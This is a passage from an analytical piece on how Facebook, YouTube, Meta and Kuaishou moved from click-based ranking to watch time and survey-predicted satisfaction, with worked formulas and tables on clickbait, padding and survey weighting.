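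A filter of this kind can catch clickbait before it disappoints readers. But it relies on familiar phrases, so a publisher can evade it by rewording the same kind of headline. Judging whole Pages also let occasional clickbait posts through and demoted honest posts from the worst offenders. In May 2017 Facebook therefore began scoring individual posts as well, as Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*.

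Facebook also split the filter in two, having found that it detected more clickbait when it treated withholding information and exaggeration separately. "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS" withholds the subject without exaggerating. A headline calling ginger tea the secret of everlasting youth is exaggerated, though it states its whole claim. Facebook trained the new filters on hundreds of thousands of labelled headlines and, by the end of 2018, had extended the demotion of clickbait to languages including Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian.

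Some spammers switched from misleading headlines to misleading images. Fortune (2017) reported that by August 2017 they were putting fake play buttons on images that linked to other sites, and posting still images as videos because Facebook's ranker favoured video. Facebook responded by demoting these posts too. It gave no figures in its 2014, 2016 or 2017 announcements for how much clickbait the changes had removed, so the effect of the changes has to be judged from other evidence, such as publishers' traffic.

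### What happened to the publishers

Upworthy gave its visitor numbers to NPR (2017). They are several times higher than comScore's, but both show a steep fall.

| Month | Upworthy's monthly visitors | Facebook's most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 87 million | Quality score for posts from Pages |
| December 2013 | 68 million | High-quality articles favoured over memes |
| January 2014 | 49 million | No further change announced |
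| November 2014 | About 20 million | Time away and ratio of clicks to discussion |
| June 2017 | About 20 million | Separate filters for withholding and exaggeration |

More than half of Upworthy's traffic loss came before February 2014, at least six months before Facebook announced any signal aimed at clickbait. Facebook's clickbait rules therefore can't explain most of the fall, though they are commonly blamed for it. The December 2013 update is a more likely cause, and other publishers that depended on Facebook lost traffic at about the same time. According to comScore, Elite Daily lost 47 percent of its traffic between November and January, and Vice lost 22 percent. But BuzzFeed grew from 22.6 million visitors to 26 million, and TheBlaze, which Digiday called an Upworthy clone, also grew.

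Readers may also have tired of the style. ComScore found that Facebook sent much less traffic to sites like Upworthy in January than in December, but that Facebook's share of those sites' traffic stayed about the same. If Facebook's ranking had been the only cause, that share should have fallen. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates on Upworthy's own site, where Facebook did not choose what to show, were about 27 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in the site's age. They suggest that the headlines worked best when the style was new, though a change in the site's visitors could have produced the same pattern.

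Upworthy's explanations for its falling traffic changed over time. It first called the late-2013 traffic a spike, and in spring 2014 its co-founder Eli Pariser took the blame for the continuing decline, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). In 2017, he told NPR that Facebook had wanted to promote its own content over other people's. The available evidence isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

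In February 2014, Upworthy introduced "Attention Minutes", a measure of active time on its pages, to answer the charge that people clicked and left, Contently (2014) reported. In 2015 it apologized for its part in spreading clickbait. "We sort of unleashed a monster," co-founder Peter Koechley said, as Nieman Lab reported. That year it let some writers go and hired others to produce original articles and video, according to Fortune (2015). It merged with the media company Good Worldwide in 2017. By then its website had less than a quarter of its peak traffic, but the company was reaching about 200 million people a month through Facebook's feed.

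### When a curiosity headline helps the reader

Upworthy's defenders could point out that many of its stories covered serious subjects that people tend to skip. Millions watched Zach Wahls's speech under a headline that made them curious, and few would have chosen a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". Viewers who were glad they had watched benefited from the headline.

Whether this defence works depends on how well readers can judge an article from an accurate headline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people see a link. For 20 of them, the first article in the table has a value of 3, and for the other 80 it has a value of −1. A plain headline lets each person tell which group they are in. The second article has a value of 1 for everybody, but it sounds dull, and only five people click on the plain headline. A curiosity headline on either article gets half of each group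 to click.

| Article | Plain headline | Curiosity headline |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable to a few | 20 clicks, total value 60 | 50 clicks, total value −10 |
| Valuable to all but dull-sounding | 5 clicks, total value 5 | 50 clicks, total value 50 |

The curiosity headline wastes most readers' time in the first case and helps them in the second, but it gets 50 clicks in both. A ranker that counts clicks cannot distinguish the two cases, and neither can a filter that uses only the headline. Facebook's 2014 signals could, at least roughly, because disappointed readers would return to Facebook sooner. Platforms therefore have a reason to keep using signals from after the click even when they have a good headline filter. The 2014 survey suggests that people usually want to decide for themselves which articles to read, though it covered headlines in general, not articles that people would have been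 glad to discover.

Researchers disagree about where clickbait begins. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025; Spanish for "I saved you a click") defines it as deliberately leaving out information to make readers curious. By that definition, the Wahls caption is clickbait however good the speech was. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of degree. Under this approach, a headline may omit information if it preserves the story's central claim, and a question is acceptable if it has no false premise. This fits the examples better, but it requires someone to compare the headline with the article. Pariser conceded that "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind" was misleading.

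Headlines can also gain clicks without withholding information. *Reading dies in complexity* finds that online news readers prefer simple writing. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) cite an analysis in which numerals raised click rates on Upworthy by 5.2 percent, more than twice the effect of a negative word.

### Headlines in 2026

Facebook still uses the clickbait rules it wrote in the 2010s. Meta's current guidelines on what it demotes include *Clickbait Links*, which covers posts that create misleading expectations by withholding information or using sensational phrasing, capital letters and excessive exclamation marks. In February, Google (2026) also announced an update intended to reduce "sensational content and clickbait" in Discover, the feed of articles in its phone app, and said that people in its tests found the feed more useful. Its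 advice to publishers now lists clickbait and sensationalism separately, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update*.

Clickbait remains common. *What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) found it in nearly half of a sample of Croatian headlines published by mainstream and fringe outlets over 20 years. Models trained on labelled headlines detected clickbait better than general-purpose language models did.

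In late 2025 Google tested AI-written replacements for publishers' headlines in Discover. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* describes an Ars Technica article that warned readers not to expect console prices for Valve's Steam Machine, which Google falsely retitled "Steam Machine price revealed". CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes another AI headline, which said the US had reversed a ban on foreign drones, above an article reporting the opposite. Google says that these are titles for "trending topics". In January 2026 it told Hollister (2026), in *Google says ai news headlines are feature not experiment*, that the headlines were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". A satisfaction score can easily miss errors like these, because someone who reads a false headline and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied.

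Publishers can use AI to choose headlines too. Jung and An took pairs of Upworthy headlines for the same article, one of which had clearly won, and tested how often language models could pick the winner. When asked which headline it would click, a small model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic's much larger Opus 5.5 was right 72.1 percent of the time. After training on the results of earlier tests, the small model reached 86.5 percent. Picking the best headline from a set, which averaged about four, was harder, and the trained model was right 46 percent of the time.

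Before training, the small model favoured headlines that asked a question, although questions lowered clicks. Asking a chatbot is therefore a poor way to find the most clickable headline, and a trained model is much better. Upworthy needed thousands of visitors to test each package, but a publisher with such a model can compare hundreds of headlines before anyone sees one. The model learned only from impressions and clicks, which don't show whether readers were glad they clicked. It also learned from tests run before October 2014, so it would need new data if readers tire of a style.

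Aperstein and colleagues try to avoid clickbait while a headline is being generated. One model steers the system towards engaging features such as curiosity or emotion, while another steers it away from clickbait. Teaching the second model what clickbait is is the difficult part. The researchers trained it on Reuters headlines, which they treated as neutral, and on exaggerated versions written by another AI. Some of the exaggerated versions did not match the instructions. For example, the AI was told to use a list or a superlative but produced "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither.

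## YouTube's change from views to watch time

In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by the clicks they would attract and began ranking them by watch time, the time people would spend watching. This was a bigger change than the one Facebook made in 2014, when it began checking how long readers stayed away after clicking a link.

### Views without viewing

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), engineers had set a machine-learning system to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. The team then noticed that users often moved from one video to the next without finishing any. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and each failed attempt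 to find the footage counted as another view.

Goodrow later gave a similar example on YouTube's blog, about a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. Suppose the fan opens five videos of people talking about the match, leaves each after ten seconds, and then watches 20 minutes of highlights. That makes six views, but the fan would have needed only one if YouTube had listed the highlights first. A system that maximized views could gain by making the right video harder to find. The highlights get 20 minutes of watch time and each of the other videos gets ten seconds, so a ranker trained on watch time would learn to put the highlights first.

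Goodrow proposed watch time as the new goal in an email to YouTube's leaders in September 2011. It took him six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that retells the story from investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.

### The 2012 change

YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time instead of views on 15 March 2012, and views fell by about 20 percent in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that he worried until he saw in the data that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising. Some creators phoned to say that YouTube must be broken. One, whose videos Goodrow described as misleading, said he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

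In October, YouTube extended the change to search results and described the results of its tests as "less clicking, more watching". Search Engine Roundtable's *Time Watched Now A YouTube Search Ranking Factor* (2012) noted that YouTube had also begun showing creators how long people watched their videos.

YouTube had explained its reasons in August. Ranking by views had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned, such as those with what the company called "cleavage thumbnails". YouTube now favoured videos that would lengthen a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched next. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and said that longer viewing would also bring creators more revenue. The company wanted to compete with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day.

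Figures from the time confirm that people watched each video for longer. Softpedia (2012) reported an average of 2.96 minutes per view in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by mid-May. Business Insider reported a rise from one minute to four in a year, probably mistaking a rise of one minute for a rise from one minute.

The initial effect on total viewing time is less clear. YouTube said that it increased immediately, but Softpedia reported that it fell. If views drop by 20 percent, each view must last 25 percent longer to keep the total the same, and the average view grew only 17 percent longer between January and May. But Softpedia also reported about as many views in May as a year earlier. Since each view was a third longer, total viewing time would have risen by about a third over the year.

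Longer views alone don't prove that viewers were better off, since a system that selects for watch time will tend to favor videos that people watch for longer. The steady number of visitors is better evidence, because it suggests that people mostly didn't miss the lost views. Together with the examples of misleading thumbnails, it makes a good case that watch time was a better proxy for viewers' benefit than clicks were.

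### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. Doerr credits the goal to Shishir Mehrotra, who led YouTube's technical work, while TechNewsWorld credits Salar Kamangar, then head of the company. Doerr told ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that a billion hours was about 20 percent of the world's television viewing.

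Before Goodrow arrived, YouTube's 800 or so employees wrote hundreds of objectives each quarter. A team of ten might have 30 or 40 and complete fewer than half. The billion-hour goal gave everyone the same objective, which managers divided into quarterly targets. The search, main app and television teams had to raise watch time by a set percentage, and gaming and virtual reality had separate targets. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, said the goal "gave our tech people a North Star", as Bergen (2019) reported in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*.

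Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that company metrics also influenced how YouTube paid its staff and designed its recommendation system. An engineer could therefore have a personal stake in watch time, in addition to the company's interest in selling more advertising.

In August 2012 people were watching about 130 million hours of YouTube a day. That figure had passed 500 million by mid-2015 and reached a billion in October 2016, which Goodrow celebrated in *You know what's cool?* the following February. Better ranking was probably only part of the reason, because the numbers of users and videos were growing too.

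### How the 2016 ranker predicted watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), a paper by YouTube engineers that became a standard reference, describes the recommender of this period. The recommender has two stages, each with its own neural network. The first, candidate generation, cuts millions of videos down to hundreds. Its network learns to predict which video a user will watch next from their past viewing, searches, and details such as location. The system then retrieves candidates by matching lists of numbers, as X's search model does.

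The second network ranks these candidates using more detailed information, such as how much the user has watched from the same channel and whether YouTube has already shown them the video without getting a click. It estimates expected watch time per impression, which is the average time a user will spend watching a video each time YouTube shows it, counting impressions without a click as zero.

To do this, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. The model gives each impression a score s and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the odds, p/(1 − p), equal eˢ. In ordinary training, every impression counts once, and the odds approximate the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without a click.

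YouTube instead counted each clicked impression in proportion to its watch time. Suppose that N impressions look identical to the model, that k of them led to clicks, and that the viewers watched for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes. The model has to give all N the same p, and training looks for the p that maximizes

(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

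p/(1 − p) = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ)/(N − k)

Now divide the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N. The top becomes E(T), the average watch time per impression, and the bottom becomes 1 − P, where P = k/N is the click rate. So

odds = E(T)/(1 − P) = E(T) × (1 + P + P² + …)

When P is small, the odds are close to E(T). *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) puts YouTube's click rate at about 0.01, which makes the odds about 1 percent higher than E(T). To rank videos for a user, the system only has to calculate eˢ for each one.

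The table applies the formula to three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Odds | True minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading "highlights" | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50/950 = 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Real highlights | 20 | 5 | 100 | 100/980 = 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Long documentary | 10 | 15 | 150 | 150/990 = 0.152 | 0.150 |

Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video first and the documentary last, while ranking by watch time reverses that order. The odds are close to the true values.

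Clicks still matter, since nobody can watch a video without starting it. Tubefilter (2017) took the paper as support for creators' belief that thumbnails and titles affect a video's ranking. Even a misleading thumbnail can help slightly. Suppose a new thumbnail for the real highlights draws 30 more people, who each leave after ten seconds, and doesn't put off any of the original 20. The video gets two and a half times as many clicks, but its total watch time rises only 5 percent, from 100 minutes to 105. Ranking by watch time therefore removes most of the reward for disappointing viewers, but not all. Counting the rest of the session, as YouTube said it did in 2012, could remove more if disappointed viewers tend to leave the site.

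The approximation also fails when P is large. *CREAD* (2024) points this out for short-video apps, where videos start automatically. If every impression plays, there are no unclicked impressions to divide by. Zhan and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, had to adapt the method. They counted a video as a success if its watch time was in the top 40 percent, then multiplied the odds by 1 minus the predicted probability of success. With an average probability of 0.4, leaving out this correction would make typical estimates about two-thirds too high.

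### More of the viewing comes from recommendations

Recommendations drove 40 percent of YouTube's watch time in early 2014 and 70 percent by late 2017, the company said in a report carried by Arab News. People were watching about a third of a billion hours a day when Wojcicki took over in 2014, so recommendations then accounted for roughly 130 million of those hours. A former YouTube engineer later put recommended viewing at 700 million hours a day in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*. On these rough numbers, recommended viewing grew about fivefold, while all other viewing grew by half, from 200 million hours a day to 300 million.

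The change suggests that YouTube was optimizing more strongly, because the system now controlled more of what people watched and its predictions had improved. A new page layout can also lead people to rely more on suggestions, so better ranking may not explain the whole change. Whatever the cause, any mistake in treating watch time as value now affected much more of what people watched on YouTube.

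### Longer videos and padding

People can spend more minutes on a long video than on a short one, even if the short one is more useful. Suppose a five-minute repair video holds viewers for four minutes on average. Its maker pads it to ten minutes and moves the answer towards the end, and viewers stay for six. Watch time per click rises by half, though viewers get the same answer and wait longer for it.

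By August 2012, some creators were making their videos longer to get more watch time. YouTube warned them that this would not necessarily work because viewers might lose interest. Other creators were shortening their videos so that people would watch a larger share of them, which YouTube said was pointless too. The warning about padding is correct, but creators still have an incentive to pad, because padding increases watch time whenever viewers sit through enough of it.

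The best data on this bias come from Kuaishou. In a sample of more than 20 billion views, Zhan and colleagues found that watch time increased with a video's length. Over 11 months, the app also shifted its impressions towards longer videos, which they attribute to the goal of maximizing watch time. A growing supply of long videos could have contributed, and they do not compare the app with a feed that had a different goal. They also argue that YouTube's method makes the bias worse because it gives more weight in training to views with longer watch times, so the model makes poorer predictions for short videos.

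To fix this, the researchers sorted videos into 30 groups by length, predicted how a user's watch time would compare with other views in the same group, and converted that prediction back into time. In a 24-hour test, each version went to 5 percent of users, or more than 15 million people. Compared with a model that predicted watch time directly, the new method increased watch time by 0.746 percent and the adapted YouTube method increased it by 0.184 percent. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

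Because the correction raised watch time, some of the bias toward long videos must have been a prediction error that reduced viewing on Kuaishou. But the corrected system still ranks by predicted watch time, so if a user is equally interested in a three-minute video and a ten-minute one, it will usually rank the longer one higher. Changing that requires a different measure. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2018) studied 5.3 million YouTube videos and proposed "relative engagement", which compares how much of a video people watch with how much they watch of other videos of similar length. A padded video would gain little on that measure, because it would be compared with videos that were long for better reasons.

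### Hours that viewers regretted

Correcting watch time for video length, even perfectly, would not capture how people later feel about the time they spent. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) tries to separate real interest from "noisy watching", the time people spend on videos they turn out not to care about. This helps when someone abandons a video after a few seconds, but not when someone watches until two in the morning and then wishes they had gone to bed.

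Critics inside and outside YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. According to Bloomberg, people inside the company warned executives about extreme and misleading videos, but executives prioritized engagement, including viewing time, and did not respond. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* goes further and blames the billion-hour goal for drawing young people into far-right politics. Its evidence is a handful of personal stories and press reports, which can't establish how common this was or whether another metric would have prevented it.

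Jim McFadden, whose recommendation engine YouTube had used for the 2012 change, was moved by a recording of a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. Arab News reported that he then realized "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". If he watched a great speech and a forgettable clip of the same length to the end, the data did not distinguish between them. He feared that too many people saw their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials as a waste. Goodrow, who had argued for watch time in 2011, later wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In January 2017 YouTube began using survey answers to predict which videos people would rate among the best they had watched recently, though maximizing viewing time remained its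 main goal.

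## Surveys and models that predict satisfaction

The survey that YouTube introduced in January 2017 went to nearly 10 percent of its 1.5 billion users. Arab News reported that one version asked about a video from the past week and offered five answers, from "one of the best" down to "one of the worst". YouTube also gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people use those buttons for different reasons. Even a survey this large covers very little of what people watch, so YouTube had to estimate how they would have rated the rest.

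### From a few answers to a score for every video

The platform takes a random sample of views and asks each viewer about one item. It then trains a model to predict the answers from other data about the viewer and the item, such as how long the person watched. The model can estimate how any user would answer about any item. To test it, engineers leave some survey answers out of the training and compare them with the model's predictions. YouTube says it runs this check continuously.

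The last step is to put the prediction into the value function. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) explain in *USM* that TikTok weights each predicted answer separately and adds it to the scores for likes and follows. Most of the predicted answers are complaints, such as "I don't like it" or that a video is sexually suggestive, hateful or spammy.

YouTube uses surveys to measure "valued watchtime". Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and the time they spent watching it counts only if they give it four or five. A simple way to predict valued watchtime is to multiply the minutes a person will probably watch by the chance they will rate the video four or five stars. Suppose someone would probably watch a compilation of clips for ten minutes, with a 30 percent chance of that rating, and a short lecture for six minutes, with an 80 percent chance. The lecture's predicted valued watchtime is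 4.8 minutes, compared with 3 for the compilation, even though the person would watch the compilation for longer.

This only works if ratings vary enough. Several participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it was hard to get people to choose anything but four or five on a five-point scale. If the chances of a high rating were 90 percent for the compilation and 95 percent for the lecture, the compilation would again rank higher, with 9 minutes to the lecture's 5.7. One YouTube survey from 2018 therefore offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

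### How YouTube combines its predictions

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that predicts engagement and satisfaction together. If one network learns to predict everything, what it learns about clicks can make it worse at predicting ratings, but a separate network for survey answers would have very little data to learn from. The ranker uses a design between the two, called Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts. Several small networks, the "experts", process the same information about the user and the video, and a "gate" for each kind of prediction sets the weight given to each expert's output. Rating predictions can then use what some experts have learned from clicks, and rely more on other experts where clicks and ratings differ.

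The ranker also has to correct for a video's position in the list. People often click on the top video because it is at the top, so a model trained on those clicks will overrate whatever the previous ranker put there. The engineers added a small side network that learns the effect of position during training, and they leave out its contribution when ranking videos for users. They report that these techniques substantially improved YouTube's recommendations.

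YouTube still had to decide how much a predicted rating should count against a predicted click. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, explain that most platforms search for the best weights for their value functions. YouTube also tuned its formula with an automated search, until it replaced the formula with a set of small neural networks. These estimate three quantities for each video and rank videos by

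score = c/(c + a) × lift

where c is the probability that a user who looks at the video in a list will click on it, and a is the probability that they will leave the list instead. Lift is how much more future reward YouTube can expect if the user clicks than if they leave. Suppose two videos have the same lift of 3. The first has a 10 percent chance of a click and a 5 percent chance of driving the user away, so it scores 2. The second has only a 4 percent chance of a click but a 1 percent chance of driving the user away, so it scores 2.4 and goes first. A user who skips it will probably still look at the next video.

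This system maximizes a reward that Wu and colleagues call "user satisfaction on watches." For details, they cite *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which uses a model to predict the ratings that users did not give. "Long-term" satisfaction is the sum of these rewards over a user's later activity, with later rewards counting for less. The training data covers only the past few days, so the networks are not trained directly on how a person feels after a year of watching.

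In live tests, the first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent compared with the old formula. Adding the chance of leaving to the score raised it by another 0.66 percent. When the engineers set the expected reward after leaving to zero, satisfaction from the list beside the video rose by 0.2 percent, but the total for YouTube fell by 0.46 percent, since people who leave one list may come back through the home page or search. The system was trained to maximize the same kind of measure, so these gains show that the optimization worked but are weaker evidence that users were better off. YouTube now tells creators that one of its algorithm's two goals is to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction".

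### Facebook, Instagram and Reels

Facebook and Instagram have both asked users whether a post was worth their time, and Instagram has also asked whether its short videos (reels) were entertaining or funny. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12 percent, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

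Meta asks Facebook Reels users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Meta's engineers turned the five possible answers into a yes or no and trained a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the main ranker's engagement predictions, so it learns, in part, which combinations of predicted behaviour indicate real interest. Its output goes into the final value function, modestly boosting videos with high predicted interest and demoting those with low. Meta also uses the survey answers earlier, when choosing candidate videos to rank.

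| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that were found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39 percent of the answers counted as a match. Meta could have been right 61 percent of the time by always predicting "no match", slightly more often than its old rules were. The table also implies that the correlation between predictions and answers rose from about 0.14 to 0.41.

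Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta says that retention improved too, but gives no figure. The higher ratings confirm that the predictions worked with real users, though they are unsurprising because the ranker selects for predicted ratings.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta have since compared three survey questions on a large video feed. They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries, then tested whether the answers helped predict if a person would return the next day. Answers about whether a video was worth someone's time or matched their interests made no significant difference. Answers about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they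 had just seen raised the accuracy of the prediction from 78 to 83 percent.

The result for interest matching is compatible with Meta's claim that its Reels model improved retention. A person's opinion of one video may be a poor predictor of whether they will come back, but a new ranking changes many of the videos they see.

When Bakhshi and colleagues included predicted answers to the third question in the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 percent. But this question is closer to the company's goal than to the user's. Someone who opens the app every night and wishes they didn't could honestly answer "very likely". A company that kept only the questions that predict return visits would have little reason to keep "worth your time", even if the answers to it better reflected what people value. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge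 that their results do not establish any longer-term value to users.

### Too few answers, and from whom

Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those viewers respond, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). This yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time would overwhelm these answers. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey data its own small set of parameters, then trained the main model to favor videos that satisfied people over those that didn't. They report that satisfaction improved in live tests.

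Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched for seven seconds or half the video. These viewers are more likely to have an opinion, but the survey leaves out anyone who stopped watching sooner. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by also surveying people who had skipped the video.

Li and colleagues also compared the survey answers with behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people had engaged less. This is a reason to trust the answers, but it also means that behaviour already provides some of the same information. Surveys add the most when the answers don't match the behaviour, such as when someone watches a video to the end and regrets it.

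People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict how likely each person was to answer, then gave more weight to answers from people who were less likely to respond. An answer from someone with a 10 percent chance of responding counts ten times, and an answer from someone with a 1 percent chance counts a hundred times. The table shows how this works for two invented groups.

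| Group | Saw the survey | Answered | Said "I don't like it" | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Reluctant | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

Of the 110 answers, 41 are dislikes, so the unweighted rate is 37 percent. Weighting lowers the estimate to 25 percent, which is correct if the people who answered are typical of their groups. But one more dislike from the reluctant group would raise the estimate to 30 percent, because each answer from that group represents so many people. Weighting also fails if annoyed people are more likely to answer than others who look the same in the data.

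After TikTok launched its survey model, user reports fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent. In surveys, complaints that videos were inappropriate fell by 2.06 percent. The drops in reports and dislikes are useful evidence because they reflect people's actions, not only their answers to the surveys used to train the model.

Even with enough answers, predictions for individuals can be poor. If half of all views satisfied people and a model predicted satisfaction for half of all views, the correlation of about 0.2 that one platform reported at the workshop would mean the model was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Several platforms also said that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics, so a platform may need extra surveys on some subjects.

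### When the prediction becomes the target

A predicted rating is a proxy, so ranking by it tends to pick out videos whose ratings the model has overestimated. Testing the model on held-out survey answers may not reveal this, because those answers concern videos that the old ranker selected, and the new one may rank highly kinds of videos that few people had rated. YouTube partly deals with this by occasionally moving a random candidate to the top of the list, which provides data on videos that the ranker would not have put there. A platform can also survey people again after changing its ranking, as Meta did for Reels.

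New surveys can show whether the model predicts people's answers correctly, but not whether the question was a good one. If viewers give five stars to a video that misleads them, a perfect model will predict five stars and recommend the video to other people it is likely to mislead.

YouTube's staff recognized from the start that false videos can satisfy viewers. In 2017 they acknowledged that if a user called a video about a faked moon landing one of the best of the week, YouTube would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said he would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". He later said that some viewers are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and YouTube now demotes such videos even when their viewers are satisfied. YouTube says that borderline content satisfies only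 a very small share of its viewers. That would protect users if YouTube ranked videos by average ratings, but a personalized model can find the few people who would rate such a video highly.

In Facebook's test with political posts, by contrast, predicting what people would find worth their time reduced misinformation. People's stated preferences may therefore favour accurate content on average, even if falsehoods satisfy some viewers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found more evidence of this among Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources,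 but did not engage with them significantly more.

The study has only 20 participants, and Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no gap between their behaviour and their stated wishes. A person counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of content at most one coin. An even split would have given each post 1.25 coins, so one coin was at most a weak rejection. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this definition. The study therefore can't establish how common a serious conflict is, though an audit of Twitter has compared people's real feeds with what they say they want.

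In interviews, the participants arranged a feed for one of three fictional young people, choosing from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random selections did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking did. Designing a feed for someone else may have made them more high-minded than they would be about their own, but it also gave them less reason to try to look good.

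People use the coin task to indicate what a feed should contain, whereas YouTube's star ratings record how they felt about one video. A person could enjoy a conspiracy video and still want few of them. Because each answer in the coin task is about a kind of content, it applies to many posts, but a platform would have to classify each post. Kim and colleagues relied partly on ratings from NewsGuard, which scores news sites for reliability, and a platform would need a comparable judgement for everything it ranks.

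## Quality signals and the difference between short and long tests

Platforms already use quality signals, which are judgements like NewsGuard's. YouTube has evaluators around the world rate news and information using public guidelines. They consider whether a video delivers what it promises, the expertise its subject requires, and the reputation of the speaker and channel. A model trained on their ratings then scores videos across the site. Other signals don't need raters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook has scored websites by how much organic traffic they get and how central they are in the web's network of links, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook also found in 2020 that content that appealed to people across the political spectrum tended to be much higher quality than content that appealed to one side.

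Negative feedback helps too, although Facebook users give it only about 0.5 percent as often as positive reactions. When Facebook began ranking partly by how likely people were to dislike a post, ratings on its "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3 percent, and what it called viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 percent less common.

Platforms sometimes look for evidence that users share their idea of quality. Several at the 2024 workshop had tried survey questions until they found ones that matched their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. A survey that agrees with a quality score is weak evidence for the score if the platform chose the question to fit. Platforms also abandon quality signals. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*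 record that in March 2023 it stopped using one that demoted news publishers the public broadly distrusted.

Most platforms give quality signals substantial weight, even though this often reduces engagement at first. Participants at the workshop generally believed that many of these signals increase retention in the long run, but an ordinary launch test is too short to show it.

### Why a two-week test can miss a loss of users

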